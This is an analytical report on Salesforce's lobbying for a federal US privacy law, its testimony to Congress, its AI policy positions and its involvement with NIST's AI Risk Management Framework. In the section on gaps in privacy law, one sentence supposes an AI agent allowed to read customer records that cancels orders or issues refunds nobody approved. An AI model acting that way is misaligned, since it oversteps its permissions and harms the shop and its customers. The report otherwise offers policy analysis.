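# Salesforce's advocacy on US federal privacy and AI policy, and its work with NIST

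## Why Salesforce began asking for a federal privacy law, 2018 to 2022

Salesforce is a San Francisco company that sells customer relationship management software, which organisations use to keep their contacts, sales and service records. It now also sells AI agents that work with those records. Since 2018 it has asked the US Congress for a comprehensive privacy law, which would cover personal data across the whole economy, and since 2023 it has presented such a law as part of the groundwork for AI rules. It has also advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance. NIST's privacy guidance is voluntary, as is the AI risk guidance it has offered since January 2023.

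Salesforce's customers are businesses, governments and non-profits, and the personal data in its systems mostly belongs to the consumers, employees and citizens those customers deal with. Edward Britan, who heads Salesforce's global privacy team, told a House subcommittee that customers use the company's services for some of their most sensitive data, and that losing their trust would endanger its ability to compete (*Written Testimony of Edward Britan*, 2023).

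Each new state privacy law changes what customers must do with the records they keep in Salesforce. The company has called state-by-state compliance "difficult and costly", adding that many of its customers are small or medium-sized. Salesforce also sells help with compliance. In an interview that Salesforce (2023) published, Britan pointed to its Privacy Center and other products that manage consent and opt-outs, and recommended its Data Cloud to companies that could no longer rely on third-party advertising data. Restrictions on third-party tracking therefore give companies a reason to buy a Salesforce product. Fifty different state laws would presumably increase demand for compliance software too, so the company has commercial reasons both for and against a single federal law.

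### Sector laws and state laws

In 2018 the United States regulated personal data sector by sector. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their claims. It covers a heart rate on a hospital chart but generally not the same reading on a fitness company's servers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates agencies that provide consumer reports. As Britan pointed out, it does not cover companies that build similar profiles to personalise content or sell goods online.

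The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, by contrast covers personal data in nearly every sector and gives people rights to see, correct and delete it. Britan traced these ideas to a 1973 US Department of Health, Education and Welfare report that called for comprehensive federal legislation, which Congress never passed. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and by the summer of 2022 Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut also had comprehensive laws.

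### Benioff's call and the company's first filing

Marc Benioff, Salesforce's co-founder and chief executive, first asked for a national privacy law on CBS television in May 2018. In remarks that Salesforce published, he said the technology industry was going through a "crisis of trust". He named Uber and Facebook, and compared Facebook to cigarettes.

In a Politico article on 19 June, Benioff argued that technology companies could win back consumers by supporting a law that gave people a reason to trust them. Without such a law, he argued, the states would produce "a patchwork of 50 different sets of regulations", as Salesforce quoted the article. Consumers' privacy would depend on their ZIP code, and companies would struggle to work out what obligations they had to each consumer. He cited Canada, Japan, Australia and the GDPR as evidence that a general law was workable.

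Benioff did not object to state laws as such, having backed a California ballot measure on privacy that Facebook opposed, and then the milder bill that the state legislature passed in its place. TechTarget's *Salesforce's Marc Benioff calls for a national privacy law* asked whether such a position was easy for a company that handles data for others and does not make money from it directly. Lindsey Finch, then Salesforce's head of privacy, replied that the company also decides how to use personal data in running its own business. That is true, but she described handling customers' data as the core business. Strict rules on exploiting personal data would have hurt Facebook's business far more than Salesforce's. This is more a reason to doubt that Benioff's position took courage than to doubt his argument.

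Salesforce gave details that autumn, after the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, asked the public how the government should approach consumer privacy. In comments filed on 9 November, Salesforce (2018) asked for a "national basic privacy law" that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce. Companies would need opt-in consent or another compelling justification to collect sensitive data. They could collect other data if they had a "legitimate interest" and the risks to the consumer did not outweigh it.

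Benioff had held up the GDPR on television as the model, but Salesforce's lawyers asked for a lighter law on several points. The company thought the GDPR's standard for anonymising data was so strict that companies had little reason to try to meet it. It wanted "personal data" to mean data about a person, not a device or a household, and gave the example of an internet-connected vending machine whose every reading would otherwise need protection. It proposed that consumers who asked to see their data first receive only a list of categories, and then be able to request more detail on anything sensitive or risky. It also wanted companies relying on legitimate interest to be able to stop serving people who opted out, arguing that a duty to keep serving them would "hamstring" customers that fund free services with advertising.

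Salesforce's position had changed by the time it renewed its call for a federal law, when three states had passed comprehensive privacy laws. It now wanted people to be able to obtain a copy of their data. It also asked for "some form of individual redress" for people harmed by violations, along with a strong central regulator. That wording could include lawsuits but does not commit Salesforce to supporting them.

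### Controllers and processors

Throughout this period, Salesforce asked for the law to separate controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to collect and use personal data, from processors, which handle the data for a controller and on its instructions. Salesforce is normally a processor for the data that customers load into its software, and a controller for data it gathers for its own purposes, such as marketing.

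The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a 2022 bill that never became law, was the closest Congress came to settling what happens when a shopper wants a retailer to delete her purchase records from Salesforce. The discussion here follows the committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), which calls controllers "covered entities" and processors "service providers".

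The retailer has to answer the shopper and decide whether an exception allows it to keep her records, because it collected them and chose what to do with them. If she writes to Salesforce instead, Salesforce does not have to make that decision. Salesforce had defended this arrangement in 2018 by saying that a processor has "limited visibility" into its customers' data and no legal authority over it.

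The retailer and Salesforce share the job of deleting the data. The retailer's staff can do it themselves because Salesforce's software lets customers find and delete personal data, as the company told NIST in comments on a planned voluntary privacy framework (Salesforce, 2019). Under the bill, Salesforce could meet its duty by supplying such tools or by deleting the records on the retailer's instruction. Otherwise, it could confirm in writing that it held no such data, that another legal obligation prevented deletion, or that an exception applied.

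Each company is liable for its own violations. If the retailer ignores the shopper's request, the retailer has broken the law and Salesforce has not, because it received the data properly. But once Salesforce actually knows of a violation involving those records, it must stop processing them. If the retailer passes on the request and Salesforce does nothing, Salesforce has broken its duty to assist. The retailer is liable for that failure only if it knew, when it handed over the data, that Salesforce would break the law. The retailer must still take reasonable care in choosing a provider, and no contract between the two companies can relieve either of its obligations.

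A company's label also depends on how it uses the data. If Salesforce had started using the purchase records for its own purposes, the bill would have treated it as a controller for that use, regardless of its label in the contract.

This arrangement suits Salesforce because the customer keeps the direct duties to the public. The distinction was already in the GDPR, and there is a sound practical reason for it, since a software supplier that deleted a retailer's records at a stranger's request would be failing to protect them.

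### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

Frank Pallone, the Democratic chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced ADPPA in June 2022 together with the committee's senior Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers. On 20 July the committee sent it to the full House by 53 votes to 2.

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) explained that the bill would let companies collect, use or transfer only the data reasonably necessary and proportionate to a service the individual had requested, or to one of seventeen permitted purposes. Companies would have to disclose what they collected and how long they kept it. People would have the right to see, correct and delete their data and to refuse targeted advertising, and companies would generally need express consent before passing sensitive data to a third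 party. Businesses that mainly make money by trading data they did not collect themselves would have to register with the FTC if they exceeded a size threshold.

Two further provisions went beyond any state law of the time. The first barred both controllers and processors from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. The second required companies holding very large amounts of data to carry out a yearly impact assessment of any algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm". The assessment had to describe the algorithm's design, purpose, training data and outputs, and the steps taken against harms such as unequal access to housing, jobs or credit.

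Developers who knowingly built an algorithm to help make consequential decisions about people had a separate duty to evaluate its design and training data before deploying it, and to send the result to the FTC within 30 days. This rule also applied to service providers, so Salesforce would not have been exempt as a processor. BSA (2022), the enterprise software trade association, welcomed the bill's treatment of service providers but wanted changes to the AI provisions. Salesforce raised no such reservation afterwards, and Britan told Congress that the company had strongly supported the civil rights section and saw substantial value in the assessments.

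ADPPA's fate depended on two old disputes. The first was over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. The second was over the private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking a law without waiting for a regulator. A 2021 Republican draft included preemption but no private lawsuits. A competing bill from Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, allowed lawsuits and displaced only state laws that gave less protection. ADPPA's sponsors combined general preemption with private lawsuits.

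The bill limited both individuals' right to sue and its preemption of state laws. Individuals could sue only once the law had been in effect for two years, and they had to notify the FTC and the state attorney general first. A company facing a demand for an injunction had 45 days to fix the alleged violation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, only the FTC and the states could enforce the general limit on data collection and the requirement for algorithm assessments. The Act preempted any state law "covered by the provisions" of the Act, including the comprehensive privacy laws of all five states. Its many exceptions preserved state civil rights laws, Illinois's law on biometric data, and Californians' right to sue over data breaches, among others.

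Cantwell thought this was a bad exchange. She told The Washington Post that the bill had "major enforcement holes" and that Congress could not override the states with a weak federal standard. She added that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, would not bring the bill to a vote. The Spokesman-Review carried the report as *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill* (2022). Cantwell did not change her mind after the lopsided committee vote a month later.

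California objected to preemption itself. The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), which enforces the state's law, voted unanimously to oppose the bill. The state's attorney general and nine other attorneys general complained to Congress that the bill set a "ceiling" on privacy rights instead of a "floor" that states could build on. On 1 September, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California declined to support the bill as written because it did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, Axios reported in *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022).

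Pelosi's reason looks weak on the bill's text as it stood. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* cited a comparison of 25 features by three advocacy groups, which judged ADPPA stronger on fourteen, California's law stronger on two, and the rest roughly equal. These groups favoured the bill, so the exact score deserves some caution, but California's law had no counterpart to ADPPA's civil rights section and allowed private suits only over data breaches. The attorneys general argued more persuasively that a federal ceiling stops states from responding to new technology. Brookings conceded that California's regime, which leaves more to later regulations, could prove easier to adapt.

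The choice between a federal floor and a ceiling mattered a great deal to Salesforce, because a floor would have let states keep adding requirements and left in place the patchwork that Benioff had complained of. Salesforce asked for uniformity, but preemption of state law, a politically risky request, does not appear among the four elements the company listed when it renewed its call. Its 2018 comments mentioned preemption only to ask that a general law leave other federal laws, such as those on banking and health, in place.

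The House never voted on ADPPA, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The following month Hugh Gamble, Salesforce's head of federal government affairs, said in the interview Salesforce published that the company had been among those "championing" the bill, and that it had stalled "as Congress tackled other priorities". That explanation leaves out the opposition of the Speaker and the chair of the Senate committee, who had each refused to accept the bill as written and had publicly given their reasons.

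## The 2023 testimony to Congress and the link from privacy law to AI rules

On 27 April 2023, less than four months after ADPPA lapsed, Salesforce asked the committee that had approved the bill to try again. Edward Britan, a privacy lawyer, testified for Salesforce before the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on innovation, data and commerce. He had been at the company for two years, after seven at Microsoft and seven at the law firm Alston & Bird.

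The hearing concerned the gaps between sector-specific privacy laws. In a memo, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Addressing America's Data Privacy Shortfalls* (2023), the majority's staff asked which consumer information these laws leave unprotected, how the gaps confuse businesses, and how new state laws add to the confusion. The staff assumed that a comprehensive law was needed, since they also wanted members to consider why Congress "must enact" one.

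All four witnesses wanted a law along the lines of ADPPA, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's printed record of the hearing, *Addressing America's Data Privacy Shortfalls* (2024). Besides Britan, they were Morgan Reed, who leads a trade association of app developers; Donald Codling, a former FBI official advising a children's payments company; and Amelia Vance, a lawyer specialising in student privacy. California's privacy agency, which had opposed ADPPA, sent a letter but had no witness.

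### What Britan asked for

Britan wanted Congress to adopt the principles behind the GDPR, with several additions. These included a ban on using personal data to discriminate and stronger protection for sensitive data, such as data on race, religion, disability, and health where HIPAA does not apply. Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, asked how the sensitive-data rules would promote equality. Britan replied that they would give people more control over such data, while the ban would protect people whether or not they acted to protect themselves.

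He returned to this idea throughout the afternoon. He told Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, that "notice and choice has failed", because most people have no time to find out what they are agreeing to. He said companies should know why they collect data, collect only what they need, and think of it as a potential liability. He told another member that rights to see and delete data were only a first step, and that ADPPA stood out for the duties it put on companies.

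Those duties included impact assessments, which Britan wanted the law to require where the risk of harm was high. He cited facial recognition as an example of a risky technology and noted that Salesforce does not offer it. Vance also valued the assessments. She told Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, that neither of the two main federal laws on children's and students' data makes companies examine how their algorithms affect children.

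Britan's written testimony mentions neither preemption nor private lawsuits, the two issues that had divided Congress over ADPPA. Members raised preemption anyway. Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, asked whether Salesforce supported state laws only until a federal law displaced them. Britan said that states should keep experimenting but that the country needed one strong standard.

Armstrong then brought up Illinois's biometric privacy law, which ADPPA would have left in force. The state's supreme court had since ruled that every scan of a fingerprint is a separate violation, so a restaurant worker who opened a cash register with a fingerprint 10,000 times could have 10,000 claims. Britan called these "tough issues" and said that Salesforce would support ADPPA's compromise on preemption if that was necessary to get a federal law. He was firmer with Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee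 Republican, and told her that a compromise with no preemption at all would be unacceptable.

This was a clearer position than Salesforce had put in writing. Reed went further and asked for full preemption. When asked to name the one provision a law most needed, he answered only "preemption," while Britan chose duties on companies that process data. Reed's best argument was that small developers struggle with differing definitions as much as with differing levels of protection. Two equally strict states can still require separate paperwork, and a federal floor would not change that. Members asked only Reed about private lawsuits, and Britan did not volunteer a view.

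Reed also described a five-person company that had one programmer work on GDPR compliance for an entire year. He told the story as a warning against 50 state regimes, but it is also evidence that a single strict regime can be expensive for small firms. Britan was asking Congress to build on the GDPR. Salesforce has many small customers, and Britan did not say how a federal law should spare them such costs.

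### From training data to AI rules

Britan wrote that the data sets used to train AI models are often discriminatory, and that a model trained on discriminatory data will produce discriminatory outputs. Britan therefore argued that the law should require companies to examine their data sets, and how they intend to use them, to counter any bias in the data.

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past lending decisions. If its loan officers turned down black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances, the model may learn to do the same. An assessment gives the bank a reason to look for that pattern before using the model.

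The argument works well for this kind of case, but bias has other sources. A bank can also introduce it by choosing a poor measure of creditworthiness, so it matters that Britan wanted companies to assess the use as well as the data. To check for racial bias, a bank usually needs to know or estimate its applicants' race, which is among the sensitive data that Britan wanted the law to protect more closely. A law that requires both bias checks and stronger protection for sensitive data therefore needs an exception for this testing.

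Britan made a much larger claim at the hearing, when Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who now chaired the full committee, gave him 30 seconds to explain how a privacy law might help with new uses of AI. He replied that "the best way" to make sure companies build AI responsibly was "comprehensive regulation of data". Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, later asked about My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat had built on OpenAI's technology and offered to its mostly teenage users. Britan conceded that he sounded like "a broken record" and gave the same answer.

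Allen's example is a good test of the claim. He worried that Snapchat would own a record of teenagers' thoughts, questions and fears, and make money from it. A law like ADPPA addresses that directly by limiting what the company may collect and letting users delete their data. But it may not help if the chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, because the company could do that while handling the teenager's data properly.

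Privacy law covers AI harms that come from the way companies obtain or use personal data. Profiling is the clearest case, including the profiles that the credit-reporting law leaves out. AI makes profiling more powerful because it can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a July 2024 Senate hearing, a speaker warns of an "inference economy" and asks whether people will allow AI companies to train models on their personal data. A privacy law can address such training too, by limiting the purposes for which a company may reuse the data it holds. A law with a civil rights section like ADPPA's can also cover discrimination in jobs, housing and credit.

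Privacy law does much less about false outputs. A chatbot can invent a court case even if its developer obtained all the training data lawfully. The right to correct personal data may help someone a chatbot makes false claims about, but it does not help a lawyer who relies on an invented case.

Privacy law does even less to limit dangerous capabilities, because a model can learn to break into computers from code and technical manuals that contain no personal data. White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members at a House hearing on AI-driven cyberattacks on 2 December 2026 indicated that existing legislation might already provide the means of enforcement. A privacy law with security requirements could reduce the data an attacker could steal, but it would not limit what the attacker's model can do.

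Privacy law also does not cover most of what can go wrong when AI systems act on their own. An AI agent may be authorized to read a shop's customer records and still cancel orders or issue refunds that nobody approved. This gap matters for Salesforce in particular because agents that work with customer records are now among its main products. Britan's argument therefore supports a privacy law as one part of AI regulation, but not his claim that such a law is the best way to make AI responsible.

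He also argued that European regulators were already examining generative AI under the GDPR, and that the United States needed a national privacy law to have a say in the rules. He told Clarke that such a law was "table stakes" for joining that conversation. This argument does not depend on how many AI harms a privacy law can reach.

Salesforce's Hugh Gamble had given a more commercial reason in the interview Salesforce published in February. He said ADPPA's rules on assessing algorithms would have helped govern fast-moving applications such as ChatGPT. Without rules, he said, some users could be harmed, and responsible, risk-averse customers might delay adopting AI. Those customers presumably include hospitals and banks, to which Salesforce wants to sell AI.

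### Whom the requests favour

Two of Britan's requests suit Salesforce especially well. The first was for the law to encourage companies to use first-party data, which they collect directly from their own customers, and to discourage third-party tracking. He argued that people can exercise their rights only if they know who holds their data. Greg Pence, an Indiana Republican, said that the data broker Acxiom had reported just 279 deletion requests in a year. At least 25 million adults had a legal right to make one. Pence blamed the company's complicated web portal, but many of those people had probably never heard of Acxiom.

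The request has a real privacy rationale, but it also favours a company that sells tools for managing first-party data. In its spring 2023 release notes, Salesforce offered a platform that combines a company's customer data from different systems and uses the resulting profiles to target advertising on Google and Meta. The term "first-party" describes where a company got the data, not how the company then uses it. In the February interview, Britan had also recommended such data because it comes with people's "explicit consent", which is hard to reconcile with his view, two months later, that most people cannot make meaningful decisions about their data.

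Second, Salesforce asked that the law give controllers and processors separate duties. As a processor, it would leave most direct dealings with the public to its customers.

In his written testimony, Britan presented the distinction as best practice, about 40 years old and built into the GDPR and other leading privacy laws. Both works he cited in support came from BSA, the software trade association, but the distinction is well established. Virginia, Colorado and other states had put it into their own laws. Salesforce evidently did not invent the rule for its own benefit, but whether the rule puts the work on the right company remains an open question.

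Vance's evidence on schools gives a reason for doubt. The federal law on student records directly regulates schools but not their technology vendors, so schools have to police those vendors through contracts. She said vendors were responsible for more than half of student data breaches, and that even a small vendor has more staff for the job than a single school. A small business that buys software from Salesforce is in a similar position.

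ADPPA would have improved on the student records law, because it put some duties directly on processors and let regulators enforce them. Treating processors differently is fair to the public only if those duties are substantial. Mistakes in dividing the duties could also be hard to correct. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had helped draft his state's privacy law, recalled that legislators had expected to fix its flaws in later years. Instead, the companies that benefited from a rule joined forces to keep it, even if it was arbitrary or unintended.

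### Risk-based regulation and the White House commitments

By the summer Salesforce was calling privacy law "a foundation" of AI regulation, which is easier to defend than Britan's claim. A post by Eric Loeb on 12 July listed privacy laws as one of seven concepts for policymakers (Salesforce, 2023). Loeb also wanted extra rules on using personal data to train generative models, so the company evidently did not think a general privacy law would be enough.

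He mainly asked for regulation to depend on risk, so that a small team building a chatbot that teaches college students to cook would face less oversight than health care providers using AI to diagnose patients. This is sensible up to a point, though the same underlying model could run both products. Much of what Salesforce sells, such as help with writing sales emails, would presumably count as low risk.

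Loeb divided responsibility much like the split between controllers and processors. In his view, developers of generative AI should answer for how they train their models and on what data. Organisations that deploy the technology decide how to use it, and should set rules for doing so. He did not explain what a company should answer for when it builds a product around someone else's model and sells it to a third organisation. Salesforce is sometimes in that position, since it uses open-source models as well as its own.

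Salesforce also did not reject licensing, which would require companies to get official permission to build or sell certain AI systems. Loeb thought that licences, or a duty to notify the government, could help hold companies to account. He wanted any such scheme to be based on risk and designed with competition and market entry by new companies in mind. He did not name any system that should need a licence, so the statement committed Salesforce to very little. He was more definite about impact assessments for high-risk systems and about telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

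In September 2023 Salesforce and seven other companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Several of the eight commitments dealt with problems outside the reach of privacy law. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems by attacking them (known as red teaming), to protect unreleased models from theft, and to help users recognise AI-generated images.

A year later, Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) reported that the company had carried out 19 red-teaming exercises internally and two with outsiders. Salesforce credited this work with a 35% reduction in toxic, biased or unsafe outputs from one marketing feature, but did not give the rate before or after. Its staff had also completed more than 350 ethics reviews of AI products, which led to over 100 standard safeguards.

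Some of the other evidence matches the promises only loosely. The company cited $18.9 million spent on rewards for people who report security flaws, but that programme covers all its technology, not just AI. It had published model cards for a number of its predictive models, describing how each model works and what data it was trained on. Under the promise on AI-generated images, the company's summary describes the ethics reviews but doesn't mention a watermark or other label.

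Salesforce later reported on its AI practices for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary international disclosure exercise. The company said it had spent more than $23 million on the rewards programme, but it still gave the red-teaming totals from September 2024.

### Testimony since 2023

A limited search up to December 2026 found no Salesforce testimony to Congress on privacy or AI other than Britan's. Benioff was probably not among the AI executives who met senators behind closed doors on 13 September 2023. An analyst argued afterwards, in Futurum Group's *Mr. Benioff Goes to Washington*, that he should join the conversation.

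Kate Goodloe of BSA, whose work on controllers and processors Britan had cited, was the enterprise software industry's witness at two later privacy hearings. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, listed her among the witnesses before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2025. She testified again on 3 June 2026, at a House panel's hearing on a new Republican privacy bill. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) named four witnesses, none of them from Salesforce.

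## Salesforce's work with NIST, 2021 to 2026

Salesforce's work with NIST has mostly concerned voluntary guidance, unlike the binding privacy law it asked Congress to pass. The main document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in January 2023 to help organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Salesforce filed few written comments of its own on NIST's AI guidance. It was more involved through its trade association and an employee who spent about two years as a fellow at the agency.

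### The AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework with companies and public bodies. NIST began in July 2021 with a request for information (RFI), a notice in which an agency asks the public for evidence and views before it acts. In the notice (Federal Register, 2021), NIST said the framework should be "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive". It also said that senior executives should be able to understand the framework and that companies should be able to use it under the laws that already applied to them.

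NIST organised the framework around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions about their claims. Under "govern", the insurer decides who is responsible for the agent and what rules its staff must follow. Under "map", it works out what the agent is for, who will rely on it and what could go wrong. It then measures those risks, for example by testing how often the agent misstates a policy, and whether it does so more often for customers who write in Spanish. To manage them, it decides which problems to fix first, whether to launch the agent at all, and what to do if it fails.

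NIST does not check any of this and cannot fine an insurer that skips it. But lawmakers can give voluntary guidance legal weight. Under a 2025 Texas AI law, for example, a company can use substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI guidance as part of a legal defence. Companies therefore have good reason to care about the wording, though Axios went too far in 2024 when it wrote that the industry would have to adhere closely to NIST's work on generative AI.

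NIST revised that wording in public. It held a workshop in October 2021 and released a concept paper in December. NIST (2021) announced that it would take comments on the paper until 25 January 2022. It released a first draft in March and asked for comments again in August on the second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). It released the final version five months later.

### What Salesforce filed itself

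Salesforce is not among the 106 entries in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. It is also missing from NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. No Salesforce comment on the concept paper has been found. BSA, Salesforce's trade association, commented in every round. Workday, another BSA member, submitted its own comments in at least three of those rounds, so BSA membership did not prevent a company from commenting separately.

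Salesforce did write to NIST about cybersecurity on 25 April 2022, the month after the first AI draft came out, when its chief trust officer, Vikram Rao, answered a request for information on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Salesforce (2022) said it used the framework across the company and had an outside firm calibrate the ratings it gave itself.

Salesforce's main complaint was duplication. Companies had to work out for themselves how NIST's framework corresponded to international standards and other security rules, and separate teams could reach different answers. Salesforce asked NIST to publish official tools and data for matching the frameworks. It said it had the resources to sort through the frameworks itself, but smaller suppliers needed clearer guidance.

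Salesforce also asked for an addendum matching the framework to the federal government's schemes for approving cloud services. It already held approvals under two of those schemes, so it could presumably have reused much of its existing evidence. It argued that a voluntary security framework could be effective if it followed existing international standards and did not add divergent practices. Benioff made a similar argument against having 50 state privacy laws.

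Salesforce's one documented filing on the AI RMF came later and concerned a companion to it for generative AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST several AI assignments. NIST (2023) then asked for views on the companion, testing AI systems, labelling and detecting AI-generated content, and international standards. NIST lists a response from Salesforce dated 1 February 2024, a day before the deadline.

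According to Axios, Salesforce urged NIST not to rely on watermarking as the main way to detect AI-generated content, and to study other methods, including retrieval. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. Rewriting a text may remove the pattern. With retrieval, the developer keeps a record of its model's output and checks suspicious text against it, which can reveal a match even after some rewording.

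Salesforce's caution was reasonable, and NIST had also asked how well watermarks last and how easily people can get around them. But retrieval requires the developer to store what its model writes, and a reply to a bank's customer may contain a lot of personal data. Storing such replies is in tension with Britan's advice to Congress on collecting less data, unless the developer stores them in a form that nobody can read back.

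Salesforce's other reported request was for guidance that works across borders. Google and IBM asked for much the same thing, so the request was not particular to Salesforce. Anthropic instead wanted NIST to spend its limited resources on a standard benchmark for generative AI. NIST said in the Federal Register (2024) that the responses had informed three of the drafts it released that spring, but with more than 200 submissions, there is no way to tell how much any one company's letter mattered.

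One of those drafts was the Generative AI Profile, the companion the RFI had asked about. Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle commented on it, as did BSA, but NIST does not list Salesforce as a commenter.

### What BSA asked for

BSA had a more detailed agenda, and several of its requests resemble positions Salesforce took elsewhere. But BSA speaks for dozens of companies, so its letters don't prove what Salesforce wanted.

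In its comments on the concept paper, BSA (2022) wanted organisations to examine what a system predicts as well as the data behind it. It also asked NIST to include impact assessments, add worked examples, and offer criteria for judging a system's overall risk without labelling whole industries "high-risk".

By September, BSA's comments on the second draft had turned largely to who should be responsible for what. BSA (2022) complained that NIST seemed to assume a single organisation could see and control an AI system from start to finish. Under the map function, NIST wanted information about the setting a system would operate in, which the customer knows, and about how its developer chose the training data, which the customer may be unable to find out. An insurer that buys an agent from a software company would have this problem.

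BSA's proposed solution was less neutral than its description of the problem. It told NIST to avoid "bright lines" in assigning responsibilities, yet proposed adding in two places that deployers "are responsible for contextual decisions" about how AI systems are used. Deployers are the organisations that put a system to use, which in Salesforce's case are mostly its customers. The proposal resembles the split between controllers and processors that Salesforce wanted in privacy law, with the same practical logic and the same advantage for the supplier.

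NIST appears to have accepted another of BSA's proposals almost word for word. In the second draft, NIST told organisations to gather feedback from "external stakeholders". BSA asked NIST to define these as people outside "the team that developed or deployed the AI system", and said the term should include a company's own staff. The final framework refers to "those external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system". BSA also wanted NIST to acknowledge that the need to consult outsiders and affected communities depends on the risk. In the final version, organisations consult them "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

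Other commenters may have asked for the same changes, but the wording is close enough to BSA's letter that the letter probably had some effect. An insurer could now collect its "external" feedback on a claims agent from another department, without asking any claimants. That is sensible for a low-risk tool and spares small companies a consultation they could not afford, but it is a real loss when the system affects whether people get paid.

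BSA (2024) set out the division of labour in more detail in its answer to the RFI that Salesforce also answered. It wanted developers and deployers each to assess high-risk systems, meaning those that decide who gets things like housing, jobs, credit or health care. Developers would tell deployers what a system is for, what it can do and where it fails. Deployers would then watch for problems in use, because developers "will not have insight into the actual use" of their systems. That is true of a company that hands over a model and has no role in running it, but less obviously true of a cloud company that runs the software on its own servers, although contracts and privacy rules may limit what its staff can look at.

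BSA's position on watermarking was similar to Salesforce's. It called watermarking an important technique but not the only one, and backed an open industry standard for recording who made an image and how others edited it. BSA also wanted policymakers to accept that companies can do their own red-teaming, because the work can expose confidential information. Salesforce did nearly all of its red-teaming internally.

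In October 2025, BSA, which still counted Salesforce as a member, wrote to NIST again to comment on the agency's plans for documenting AI datasets and models.

### A Salesforce employee at NIST

Kathy Baxter, who leads Salesforce's responsible AI practice, recalled reading a draft of the AI RMF during the public comment period and thinking, "this thing isn't usable", in Tech Brew's July 2024 interview *Salesforce's principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide*. She told NIST that if a motivated expert could not use the framework, nobody else could. By July 2022 she was taking part in its working groups, according to EqualAI (2022), a non-profit whose board she joined that month.

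NIST made Baxter a visiting AI fellow. She said she was the first from outside academia, and that the agency had to create a new job code so she could work there without pay. She was finishing her second year as a fellow when she gave the interview, so she probably started around the time of the second draft. She thought the final version was "significantly more usable" than the one she first read. She had also given NIST "a ton of feedback" on its generative AI update, which may be why Salesforce sent no comment on the draft profile.

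She planned to spend a third year on ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme for testing AI systems, but she probably did not do much of this work. In a biography last updated on 1 November 2024, Salesforce already described the fellowship as something she had done "previously".

NIST gained expertise from this arrangement, because it was writing for practitioners and Baxter was one. She had tried to use the draft and said bluntly that it had failed. She also said that nobody from industry was taking part. This cannot be true of the drafting as a whole, because Google, IBM and Microsoft had all answered the 2021 RFI. It is more plausible as a description of the fellows, who included academics such as Sina Fazelpour of Northeastern University, whom NIST (2022) listed as a speaker at its October workshop.

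The arrangement also risked giving Salesforce influence over NIST's guidance. NIST did not pay Baxter, so Salesforce presumably paid her while she helped write guidance for products that it sells. Asked in an interview how her job had changed, she said she increasingly worked with the company's government affairs team to engage with policymakers, and gave the fellowship as an example. In the same interview she repeated Salesforce's call for a federal privacy law. None of this shows that she shaped the framework to suit her employer, and making a document easier to use also helps Salesforce's competitors and customers. But the company does not seem to have kept her public service separate from its lobbying.

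Baxter's changes are also much harder to trace. Anyone can compare BSA's letter with the final framework to see which suggestions NIST took, but NIST does not appear to have published a similar record of her suggestions. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, both commented on the second draft, but few groups like these could lend NIST an employee for two years. If NIST published what company fellows propose, it would reduce the risk and lose little of the expertise.

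In 2022 Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, joined the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. Salesforce has cited the committee as part of its partnership with NIST, but the committee did not write NIST's guidance. The committee's chair was Miriam Vogel, the head of EqualAI, whose board Baxter joined in the summer of 2022.

Salesforce also made a quick-start guide to the AI RMF for its customers, which it said would help them understand the risks and capabilities of AI. Such a guide can be useful to a small business with no AI specialists. It may also make the business more comfortable buying AI from Salesforce.

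### The AI safety consortium and its successor

On 8 February 2024, NIST (2024) announced the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), a group of outside organisations that would support the agency's new AI Safety Institute. The first group had more than 200 members, so membership was not a significant distinction. NIST (2024) named members as varied as Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation.

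Salesforce said it looked forward to joining working groups, hosting meetings and sharing its expertise in building and deploying AI. Neither Salesforce nor NIST seems to have published an account of any specific contribution by the company. Salesforce may still have contributed, because some of the consortium's work may have been private, but membership alone is weak evidence that it did.

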